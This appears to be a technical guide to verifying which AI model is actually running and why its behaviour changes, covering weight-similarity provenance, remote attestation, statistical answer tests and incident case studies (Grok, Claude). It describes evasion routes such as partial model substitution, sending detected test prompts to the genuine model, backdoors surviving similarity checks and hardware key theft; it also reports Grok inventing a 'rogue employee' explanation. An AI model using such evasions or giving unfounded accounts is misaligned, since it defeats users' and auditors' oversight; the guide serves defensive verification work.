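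A high score is excellent evidence of where the copy came from, but it doesn't show that the copy is faithful. Ordinary quantization already lowers the score from 1 to 0.998, and a backdoor that changed 0.02% of the weights might not lower it noticeably further. A user could mistake the high score for a sign that the copy is safe, when it only identifies which original to re-derive the copy from.

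On 15 real models whose publishers had documented their history, the tool named the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among its candidates, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. It declines to name a parent when the evidence is inconclusive, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

The tool can also estimate the proportions of a merge. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in one parent, 0.60 in the other and 0.54 in the merged model. If the first parent's share is a, then 0.50a + 0.60(1 − a) = 0.54, so a is 0.6. The tool finds the shares that best fit about 500,000 weights at once. It requires the shares to add up to one, which makes the calculation depend on the parents' differences instead of on what they have in common. This matters because the parents usually descend from the same base and are nearly identical. In one test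 with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

This could fill a gap in a company's lineage graph, such as a lost merge record, but only if the investigator already has the right candidate parent models.

### Which model came first

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) compares methods by the access they need and whether they can identify the parent.

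| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Testing | Answers from both models | Whether two models are related | No |
| PhyloLM | Answers from every model | A family tree based on similar answers | No |
| MoTHer | The weights of every model | A family tree | Yes |

MoTHer links the models whose weights are closest. It identifies the parent in each pair using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. Kurtosis tends to shift steadily as training continues.

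*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third member of the family instead. A parent model can be pictured as a point, and two fine-tunes as points that have moved away from it in unrelated directions. Seen from the parent, the two fine-tunes are at about a right angle, so the cosine of the angle is close to 0. Seen from one of the fine-tunes, the parent and the other fine-tune lie in roughly the same direction. If both fine-tunes have moved equally far, the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is about 0.71. The investigator therefore measures the cosine from each of the two models being compared, and the one with the lower value is probably the parent.

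The mathematics also shows that the method picks the right parent only if ρ is less than λ/2, where ρ is the cosine between the two fine-tunes' movements and λ is the distance the suspected child has moved divided by the distance the third model has moved. For example, if the child has moved half as far as the third model, λ/2 is 0.25, so a ρ of 0.3 would make the child look like the parent. This could happen with two fine-tunes on similar data.

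In tests on 176 language models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of pairs. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from unverified descriptions on Hugging Face, and looked mainly at direct descendants of a single base model. There is less evidence for longer chains, although the method recovered the right order in all five that they tested.

A family tree also can't represent the merged model from the last section, because a tree allows each model only one parent. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that undocumented merges are still an unsolved problem for MoTHer.

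### What similarity can establish

A high similarity score on the weights is strong evidence that two models share an origin. It doesn't show who did the copying, whether they had permission, what data they used, or whether the result is safe. Cisco's *Model Provenance Constitution*, which defines when one model counts as derived from another, sets a stricter standard. Besides statistical similarity, the investigator needs official documentation, a direct check of the checkpoints, or an established third-party analysis, and in doubtful cases should treat the models as unrelated.

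That default makes sense for accusations of copying but not for security. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, an operator whose model might descend from it should assume it does until a closer check rules that out.

A low score doesn't prove independence either. Cisco's definition includes distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers. The new model has its own weights, so comparing weights won't reveal the connection. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) is designed to separate distilled models from modified copies. It grouped fine-tuned, pruned and quantized copies with their originals, and distilled models with unrelated ones.

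Someone can also disguise a copy by rearranging its weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged. Thakur and Khoury's score still worked after the rearrangements they tried, while earlier methods weakened or failed. However, their main benchmarks used small models. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that attackers have already defeated fingerprints that researchers thought were robust.

A test can show a pattern across a group of models without reliably identifying the parent of any one of them. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied Cisco's kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which descend from Alibaba's Qwen. Among the 15 closest matches to each Qwen-based Nemotron model, 20.9% on average were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. For Llama-based Nemotron models, none of the closest matches were Qwen models. The pattern fits NVIDIA's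 documentation, but 20.9% is only about three matches in 15, so the list wouldn't identify the parent of a single undocumented model.

Comparing the models' behaviour gave a similar ranking. It also placed Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights closer to Qwen than expected by chance. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teacher models could be responsible, though they can't rule out differences between the two catalogues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still lists model provenance and forensics among the field's unsolved problems.

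When a similarity score suggests a parent for a quantized copy, an investigator can confirm it by quantizing that parent with the recipe in the copy's file header. If every tensor matches, the copy's weights are a faithful conversion of the parent's. An undocumented fine-tune can't be checked this way unless someone kept the data, code and settings, so the investigator should record its parent in the lineage graph as inferred, with the method and the score.

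## Confirm which model is running

The checks so far all need access to the model's files, but a customer who sends a question to someone else's server gets back only text. The provider could verify the right release, then load a cheaper copy and keep answering under the same name. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that providers can serve smaller models than customers expect. Allen and colleagues say it isn't uncommon for organizations to run, or be suspected of running, a different program from the one they claim to run.

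What a user can establish depends on who runs the server and whether the weights are public.

| Situation | What the user can compare against | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| You run the server | The files themselves | Digest check at startup and a record of the run |
| A provider runs open weights | The public release | Remote attestation, statistical tests, activation fingerprints |
| A provider runs closed weights | Earlier answers, and any digest the provider publishes | Remote attestation, possibly proofs of inference |

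### On your own server

*Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a free program that starts llama.cpp's server on a local machine. The program reads a manifest with the model's expected size and SHA-256 digest, and does not start the server if the model file is missing or either value differs. For a GGUF file, the model digest covers most of the release. The program can also check the digest of the server program. It removes inherited settings that could change how the server runs, then records the digests, the start command and the options in use.

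Fisa acknowledges that someone could still replace the file between the check and the load, and that neither the manifests nor the run records are signed. The run records describe the same program that writes them, so they prove nothing to an outsider. A company could fix part of this by sending each record to a separate machine that signs and stores it.

The evidence that Caleta works is still limited. Its tests on three operating systems used a 45-byte dummy file in place of a model, and the only test with a real model used a 491 MB Qwen model on one Windows computer. The mechanism is simple, though, and an operator can test it by changing one byte of a model and trying to start the server.

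### Remote attestation, step by step

A remote user can't inspect the server's disk, so the evidence has to come from hardware that the operator can't easily override. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run a whole virtual machine in a trusted execution environment, the kind of isolated area that Atlas uses for training. Remote attestation lets a user check what started inside it:

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial code and configuration as it starts. This hash is the measurement.
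2. The server program reads the model's files and computes their digest.
3. The server creates a key pair for encrypted connections and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The user's software sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The server hashes the nonce, its public connection key and the model's digest together, and passes the result to the processor.
6. The processor puts this value in a report beside the measurement, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
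7. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and recomputes the hash from step 5. If everything matches, it sends the prompt, encrypted to the key in the report.

The hash in step 5 could be:

SHA-256(nonce ‖ connection key ‖ model digest)

The symbol ‖ means that the server joins the values end to end. Each of the three prevents a different deception.

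| Left out of the report | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Send an old report from before a change in the software |
| Connection key | Show a report from a protected machine and answer from an unprotected one |
| Model digest | Load other weights into the approved server program |

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) uses the nonce and connection key in this way to attest the routers that pass requests to different models. Each check protects only one connection, so a user who attests a router learns nothing about the model behind it unless the router makes the same check on the next server.

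### What fails without the model's digest

The model's digest is easy to forget because the processor doesn't need it to produce a valid report. Suppose two machines run the same open-source server, with measurement 6ad1. One loads the genuine Llama release, with digest 83c0, and the other loads a copy with a backdoor, with digest f95e. The weights are on a separate disk and load after startup, so the processor measures the same software on both machines. Both reports contain 6ad1 and have valid signatures, so a user who checks only the measurement will accept either machine.

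When the report includes the digest, the user's software rejects the second machine because its digest isn't 83c0. However, the processor has only signed the digest that the server program supplied and hasn't checked the model itself. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the user trusts this digest because the measurement identifies the server program, and anyone can read that program's source code to confirm that it hashes the weights it loads. This argument fails if the source is secret or if the program can later load a new adapter without updating the digest.

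The user also needs a way to connect the measurement to the source code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that attestation shows which code is running but not whether it is harmless. Someone has to audit the source, and others have to be able to build it and get the same measurement.

The digest should be the root hash of the whole release, not just of the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the check to individual answers. Its digest covers the base model and its adapter, and a second signed statement ties that digest to the inputs, the system prompt and the output.

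With closed weights, the user has no file to hash, but a digest still shows whether Friday's model is the same as Monday's. It can also link the model to a test result. *Attestable Audit* describes a scheme in which a testing program runs in protected hardware, tests the secret weights on a benchmark (for example, resistance to prompt injection) and certifies the score for that digest. If the provider's server later reports the same digest, the user knows that the score belongs to the model that is answering, without seeing the weights.

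### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple probably runs the largest deployment with published measurements. *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple announced it in 2024 and promised to record the measurement of all its server code in a public transparency log and to publish the software images within 90 days. Before sending a request, a device checks that the server's attested measurement matches a release in the log, then encrypts the request to that server's key, so a server running unlisted software can't decrypt it.

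Apple's Private Cloud Compute gives strong evidence about which software is running, but less about which model. Apple protects model files with the same integrity system as the code, but its public commitments cover measurements of code and don't mention digests of weights. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers inspect the log and run the server software with demonstration models on a Mac.

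In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues examined the service from outside. They couldn't rebuild the published programs from source, because Apple releases only part of the source and the builds aren't reproducible. They also found that the servers accepted access tokens with an erased signature, although the published source contains a signature check, which was apparently switched off. The flaw doesn't affect the choice of model, but it illustrates why reading source code isn't enough to establish what a server does.

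Dittmar and colleagues checked whether the model had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026 by repeating selected requests and comparing the answers, which stayed the same. So even with this service, outsiders had to rely on the model's behaviour to learn about it.

In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine Intel's protected virtual machines, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. NVIDIA says these are Blackwell GPUs, its recent data-centre generation. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet. Attestation of the components that could leak user data depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple said at launch that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

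### What protected GPUs cost

A large model does most of its computation on the GPU, so protecting the processor alone isn't enough. In confidential mode, the GPU isolates its memory from the host, encrypts its traffic with the processor and produces its own attestation report. *C8s* (2026), a design for Kubernetes clusters, adds the GPU's report to the processor's so the user can verify both together. Without the GPU's report, an operator could connect a protected processor to an ordinary GPU without the user knowing.

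Two 2026 studies give very different costs for running models this way.

| Study and set-up | Measured cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| B200, one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| B200, four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| B200, eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| B200, one GPU, standard software with poor settings | 35% to 39% |
| H100, one GPU, Mistral-7B | 15.0% less throughput, 21.8% longer wait for the first token |
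| H100, one GPU, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% less throughput, 27.8% longer wait |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They compared the same machine with protection on and off, and traced the slowdown to communication. Each instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. A simulated step with 181 separate instructions slowed from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the same instructions as one reusable sequence, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. With several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds a delay that recording the instructions can't remove.

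*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured throughput on a rented Google Cloud machine. It reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower, protected speed. As percentages of normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%, the figures used in the table. The study didn't profile the software, so part of the loss may be avoidable.

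Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have a reason to prefer low figures. But the paired design is sound, and the mechanism explains the difference between their best and worst results. An operator should plan for a loss of 15% to 20% on an untuned H100 and treat 1% to 3% as a target for newer hardware. Neither study measured how long attestation takes. Wang and colleagues left Secure Boot off, so their figures aren't for a fully secured machine.

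### Physical attacks on the hardware

Anyone who steals a processor's attestation key can sign a report with any measurement and any model digest. Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech stole such keys in 2025 with an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and extracted keys from it. The device cost less than $1,000, and the Intel machines they attacked were fully up to date. With the stolen keys, they could run an unprotected GPU workload and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check.

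*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites two related attacks, BadRAM (2025) and Battering RAM (2026). Both make two memory addresses point to the same physical location, which lets an attacker bypass the processor's memory protection. Battering RAM uses a cheap device on the memory connection.

Intel and AMD treat attacks that need physical access as outside the scope of these products' protection, and Spoczynski and colleagues exclude them from Atlas too. That limit is reasonable when the threat is a remote intruder or another customer of the same cloud, but it leaves a serious gap when the customer suspects the provider, which has physical access to the machines. In that case, attestation makes cheating harder because staff would have to tamper with hardware, but it can't rule cheating out.

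Apple's ledger partly addresses this problem. A key from a machine bought second-hand would be useless if the user's software accepted only machines listed in the ledger. An attacker would have to gain access to a listed machine and, where two manufacturers vouch for a component, defeat both.

### Test the answers against reference weights

Most providers offer no attestation. If the weights are public, a customer can run the genuine model and compare its answers with the provider's. Two servers running the same model can give different answers to the same prompt because of random sampling, so the customer has to collect many answers from each and test whether they could come from the same distribution.

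Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It uses a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions where the text matches, and calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

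Suppose the averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.36. Then MMD² is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.10. If the models were identical, MMD² would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.10 is large, the customer can repeatedly mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate MMD². If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value of 0.10 or more, the customer concludes that the models differ.

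The test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then applied it to commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of the 11.

A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because the provider might have quantized the model, used another prompt template or made a mistake in its software. A pass is even weaker evidence, because the test prompts almost certainly won't contain a backdoor's trigger, and a provider that recognises the test could send those prompts to the genuine model.

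A provider can also hide a substitution well by making it on only some requests. If the provider uses the cheaper model for a fraction q of requests, the difference between the two distributions is q times what it would be if every request were substituted, so MMD² is multiplied by q². At one request in ten, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the customer needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

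### Activation fingerprints

A provider that cooperates can supply better evidence than text. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which depend on the exact weights and input. TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, turns some of them into a short fingerprint:

1. The provider takes the largest activations from the model's last layer and notes their positions.
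2. It encodes these values compactly, in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of the answer.
3. The verifier runs the expected model on the prompt and the finished answer, and compares its own activations with the encoded ones.
4. It accepts small differences, since different GPUs round differently, and rejects large ones.

A 1,000-token answer needs about 8 KB of verification data. Checking is much faster than generating because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. Ong and colleagues report checks up to 100 times faster than the original run, and in their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

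The fingerprint shows that the expected model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with a smaller model, then run the expected model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. This would cost more than using the smaller model alone but less than generating the answer with the expected model.

Checking the chosen words closes much of this gap. In *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025), the provider and verifier share the random seed used to choose words, so the verifier can predict almost every token. The test distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Like TOPLOC, it requires the verifier to run the model, so only the provider or an auditor with access could check a model with closed weights.

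### Check the calculation itself

Another approach leaves the heavy computation on an ordinary GPU and checks the results. Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To test whether a GPU's result C equals A × B, a checker can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so ten independent checks will all miss it less than once in 1,000 times.

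*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes Slalom, a 2019 system that used this idea with the checker inside protected hardware. Slalom exposes the weights to the GPU, so it doesn't suit a model owner who wants to keep them from the machine's operator. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) extends the approach to attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. In this version, the GPU carries out a chain of operations and returns only selected results to the checker, which reduces traffic between the two.

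Zero-knowledge proofs of inference apply the same kind of proof as Kaizen to single answers. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a value similar to a digest, and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The weights stay secret, so in principle this suits closed models best. As with proofs of training, the obstacle is the computation needed to make the proof. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes on a GPU and was smaller than 200 KB. Faster systems have followed, but a chat service can't add minutes to every answer. A provider could more realistically prove a random sample of answers, as long as it commits to all of them before learning which ones the auditor will pick.

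### Changes after loading

The results of all these methods can become out of date while the server runs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest for every answer. If a fault changes a weight an hour later, each new statement will still contain the old digest.

Memory errors can flip single bits, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which nobody would notice. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin every answer that uses the weight.

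Attackers can cause such errors on purpose. Repeatedly reading certain rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar used it on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU and reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to under 1% by flipping one bit. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits and stopped the attack, but it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. Operators should turn it on and never share a GPU with strangers.

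Error correction doesn't help if an intruder who has broken into the server program overwrites weights through normal commands. The operator can detect this only by checking the weights in memory again.

| Repeated check | What it can find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Send fixed prompts and compare the answers | Serious damage | Misses small or targeted edits |
| Hash the weights in GPU memory | Any changed bit | Uses time and bandwidth |
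| Restart from verified files | Nothing, but it removes most changes | Interrupts the server |

Fixed prompts take little enough compute to run every few minutes. The operator should compare next-token probabilities within a small tolerance instead of requiring identical text, because rounding can vary with the number of requests the GPU handles together.

Hashing the memory takes more preparation. Serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, so their digest in memory won't match the one in the manifest. The operator has to compute a reference digest right after a verified load and compare later digests with it. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for copying data out of a protected GPU, so moving 140 GB to the processor would take around 14 seconds, plus hashing time, which is a small burden once an hour. The hashing program should be part of the attested software,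 since an intruder who can overwrite weights may also be able to alter an ordinary monitoring script. If a check fails, the operator should take the server out of service and treat every answer it gave since the last successful check as suspect. The operator can identify those answers only if the logs connect each one to the server that produced it.

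## Trace a change in behaviour to its cause

When a deployed model starts giving worse answers, the operator's teams have often changed several things at about the same time. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system that answers questions from a collection of documents and gets worse over two weeks. During that time, the operator's teams rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, tightened a filter on the answers, and edited the system prompt. Response times and error rates look normal because none of these changes makes the software crash.

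A lineage graph would list all three changes as possible causes and let the investigator set aside every component whose digest stayed the same. To find out which change caused the damage, the investigator would still have to run the same questions through the system with and without each change, keeping everything else fixed. The effect of a change is the difference between the two average scores.

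Using the same questions also rules out the possibility that behaviour changed because users started asking harder ones, a cause that no lineage graph shows.

### What to log with each response

An investigator can recreate the old and new systems only if somebody recorded what they were. Cesarano and Monperrus want the server to tag every response with the versions that produced it, and they say that mainstream serving software doesn't yet do this.

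| Record with each response | Detail that is easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Digest of the weights | Use the quantized copy that ran, not its original |
| Digest of the prompt template | A server option may have replaced the one in the release |
| Digest of the system prompt | Hash it before the application inserts names and dates, or every digest will differ |
| Digest of the adapter | One server may switch adapters between requests |
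| Snapshot of the document index | Add the identifiers of the documents it returned |
| Digest of the filter's rules | Note whether the filter changed or blocked this answer |
| Decoding settings | Log the values in force, including the random seed and any reasoning-effort setting |
| Server build | Include the GPU driver, the type of processor and the server that answered |

The server that answers a request should write the log entry, using digests it computed when it loaded the files. If the router writes the entry instead, the log will show where the request was meant to go, even if it went somewhere else.

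The log takes little storage if the operator saves each configuration only once. Written out as text, the fields in the table take roughly 1,000 bytes per request, or about 1 GB a day for a million requests. But most requests share the same configuration, so each entry can refer to it by a 32-byte digest. Adding a request number, a time, a server number, a seed and digests of the prompt and answer brings each entry to about 136 bytes. At a million requests a day, that is 136 MB a day, or 50 GB a year, before any database overhead. Keeping the conversations as well, at perhaps 8 KB each, would add about 2.9 TB a year.

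Conversations are also the sensitive part of the records. Fisa's Caleta leaves prompts and answers out of its run records, and by default its benchmark reports keep only a prompt's digest and length. An ordinary digest hides a short prompt poorly, because anyone can hash likely prompts and look for a match. Computing the digest with a secret key prevents this. An operator can then keep version records for every request but keep the text only for requests that users report.

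To protect the log from alteration, the server can include the digest of each entry in the next one:

digest 500 = SHA-256(digest 499 ‖ entry 500)

If someone edits entry 300, its digest and all later digests change. An insider who controls the whole log could recompute them all. To guard against this, the server should send its latest digest every few minutes to a separate machine, which should sign and keep it. The insider could still rewrite entries made since the last signed digest, or make the server write false entries. If the operator stores conversations outside the chain and keeps only their keyed digests inside it, staff can delete a user's text without breaking the chain.

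### Three changes and eight combinations

In the example from Cesarano and Monperrus, suppose the index changed on day 2, the filter on day 6 and the system prompt on day 11. The production log then covers only four configurations: no changes, the new index alone, the new index and filter, and all three changes. It contains no answers from the new prompt with the old index, so even a perfect log isn't enough to separate their effects.

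The team can create the missing combinations on a test server. Three changes, each present or absent, give eight combinations. The scores below are invented, and each is the percentage of correct answers to the same 1,000 questions.

| Index | Filter | System prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 90% |
| New | Old | Old | 89% |
| Old | New | Old | 88% |
| New | New | Old | 87% |
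| Old | Old | New | 89% |
| New | Old | New | 80% |
| Old | New | New | 87% |
| New | New | New | 78% |

The main effect of a change is the average score of the four combinations that include it minus the average of the four that don't. The filter's main effect is 85 − 87 = −2 points. The index's is 83.5 − 88.5 = −5 points, and the prompt's is also −5 points.

The new index and the new prompt interact, which the two −5s don't show. The new index lowers the score by 1 point with the old prompt (90 to 89, and 88 to 87) but by 9 with the new prompt (89 to 80, and 87 to 78). The difference, −8 points, is the interaction. Perhaps the new prompt restricts the model to answering from the retrieved documents, and the new index often retrieves the wrong ones. Of the total fall of 12 points, 1 comes from the index alone, 2 from the filter, 1 from the prompt alone and 8 from the combination of index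 and prompt.

A team that tried each change alone on the old system would have found losses of 1, 2 and 1 points, and would probably have blamed the filter. In the full set of results, undoing either the index change or the prompt change recovers 9 of the 12 lost points. The prompt change is probably quicker to undo, but someone still has to fix the index.

The team can run this test only if it kept the old versions. If the new index overwrote the old one, the team can't test four of the eight combinations. The team must also switch each index together with its embedding model. The number of combinations doubles with each added change, so ten changes would give 1,024. A team with that many changes can undo half of them at a time to narrow the list, but this can mislead if the harm comes from two changes in different halves.

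### How many questions a test needs

A small test set can't reveal a small drop. If both versions answer the same questions, the number needed is roughly:

n = 7.85 × s ÷ d²

Here d is the drop and s is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real drop. Suppose accuracy falls by 3 points because 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% change from wrong to right. Then s is 0.07 and n is about 610.

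| Drop from 90% | Same questions for both versions | Different questions for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 14,800 each |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 3,800 each |
| 3 points | 610 | 1,800 each |
| 5 points | 280 | 680 each |
| 10 points | 110 | 200 each |

The middle column assumes that 2% of answers improve in every case. With eight combinations, measuring an interaction takes roughly four times as many questions as measuring a main effect of the same size. In the invented example, 1,000 questions are plenty to detect the 8-point interaction and just about enough to detect the filter's 2-point effect, but the 1-point losses could still be chance.

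### Why a replay may not match

An investigator may also want to replay a bad answer by sending the logged prompt to the logged configuration. The result may differ even if every digest matches, because most services choose each token partly at random. One normal answer is therefore weak evidence that there is no fault. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, it will not appear in 50 replays more than a third of the time, and the investigator needs about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

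At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, but rounding can still change which token that is, and the rounding can vary with the number of requests processed together. In bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too.

To avoid both problems, the investigator can feed the logged answer back through the expected model and check the probability it assigns to each token. Auditors use a similar method to detect a substituted model. A token with almost no chance of appearing points to a fault, whatever the random seed was.

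Some faults disappear during a replay. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic describes a compiler bug that gave completely wrong results only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a processor handles together). The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who replayed one failed prompt alone on a test machine could easily have seen a correct answer, so the log should include the batch size too.

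### Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that answers users on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement from the next day. According to the statement, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's review of prompt edits.

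So xAI had a record of when the prompt changed, and it publicly named a cause within about two days. The explanation is convincing because the answers matched the instruction, although xAI published no comparison with the old prompt. Outsiders had no earlier prompt to compare, because xAI only began publishing its prompts after the incident. VentureBeat points out that the company also didn't release the text of the change, name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review.

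Grok generated replies blaming a "rogue employee". Investigators should give such answers no weight, because a language model has no record of who edited its prompt unless somebody supplies one.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

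xAI's published prompts didn't give outsiders a reliable record. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages after an update that was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time, and traced the behaviour to three instructions in the prompt. Such tests can establish a cause, but xAI gave no scores. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows published prompts, found that one of the three lines had never appeared in xAI's public prompt history, which staff updated by hand. According to xAI, the update had brought in old instructions through another part of the code. Logging a digest of the full prompt with each answer and checking it against the public version would have exposed the mismatch.

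Other companies give outsiders even less information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic shared its prompts but left out the tool descriptions.

### Three faults in Claude

Between August 5 and mid-September 2025, three errors in Anthropic's serving system, not in the model's weights, made some of Claude's answers worse.

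| Fault | Began | What it affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4, reaching the last platform on September 18 |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on September 2 |
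| New token-selection code exposed the compiler bug | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from September 4 to 12 |

The first fault ran for 30 days before Anthropic fixed it. Users complained in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late that month. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in those weeks had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

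The full picture emerged slowly in the company's public notices. A notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) on September 9 listed two resolved issues. On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the second issue and said the company had found the root causes. The September 17 account described three separate faults.

Anthropic evidently had good deployment and routing records, because it could later give exact dates and shares of traffic. But it lacked a way to connect each complaint to the changes behind it. Its tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. If each complaint had been labelled with the server and build that produced the answer, staff could have compared complaint rates between the two types of server within days, without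 access to anyone's conversation.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it rolled back the change as a precaution. An incident record should therefore list the bug as only a possible cause for Sonnet 4.

### The same problem in Claude Code

Seven months later, three overlapping changes caused similar confusion in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. The service for outside developers was unaffected.

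The deletion bug took over a week to find and confirm. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The short-answer instruction stayed in the prompt for four days. Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop, although weeks of earlier tests had found nothing.

A team that runs enough evaluations will see a drop in one of them by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations or questions it used. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The company says the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so this was probably a real interaction like the one in the invented example.

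Users can tell from their own logs that a model's behaviour changed, and when, but they can't switch the provider's changes on and off to find the cause. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers

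A badly chosen test set can exaggerate a change in behaviour, as a 2023 dispute showed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. It first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

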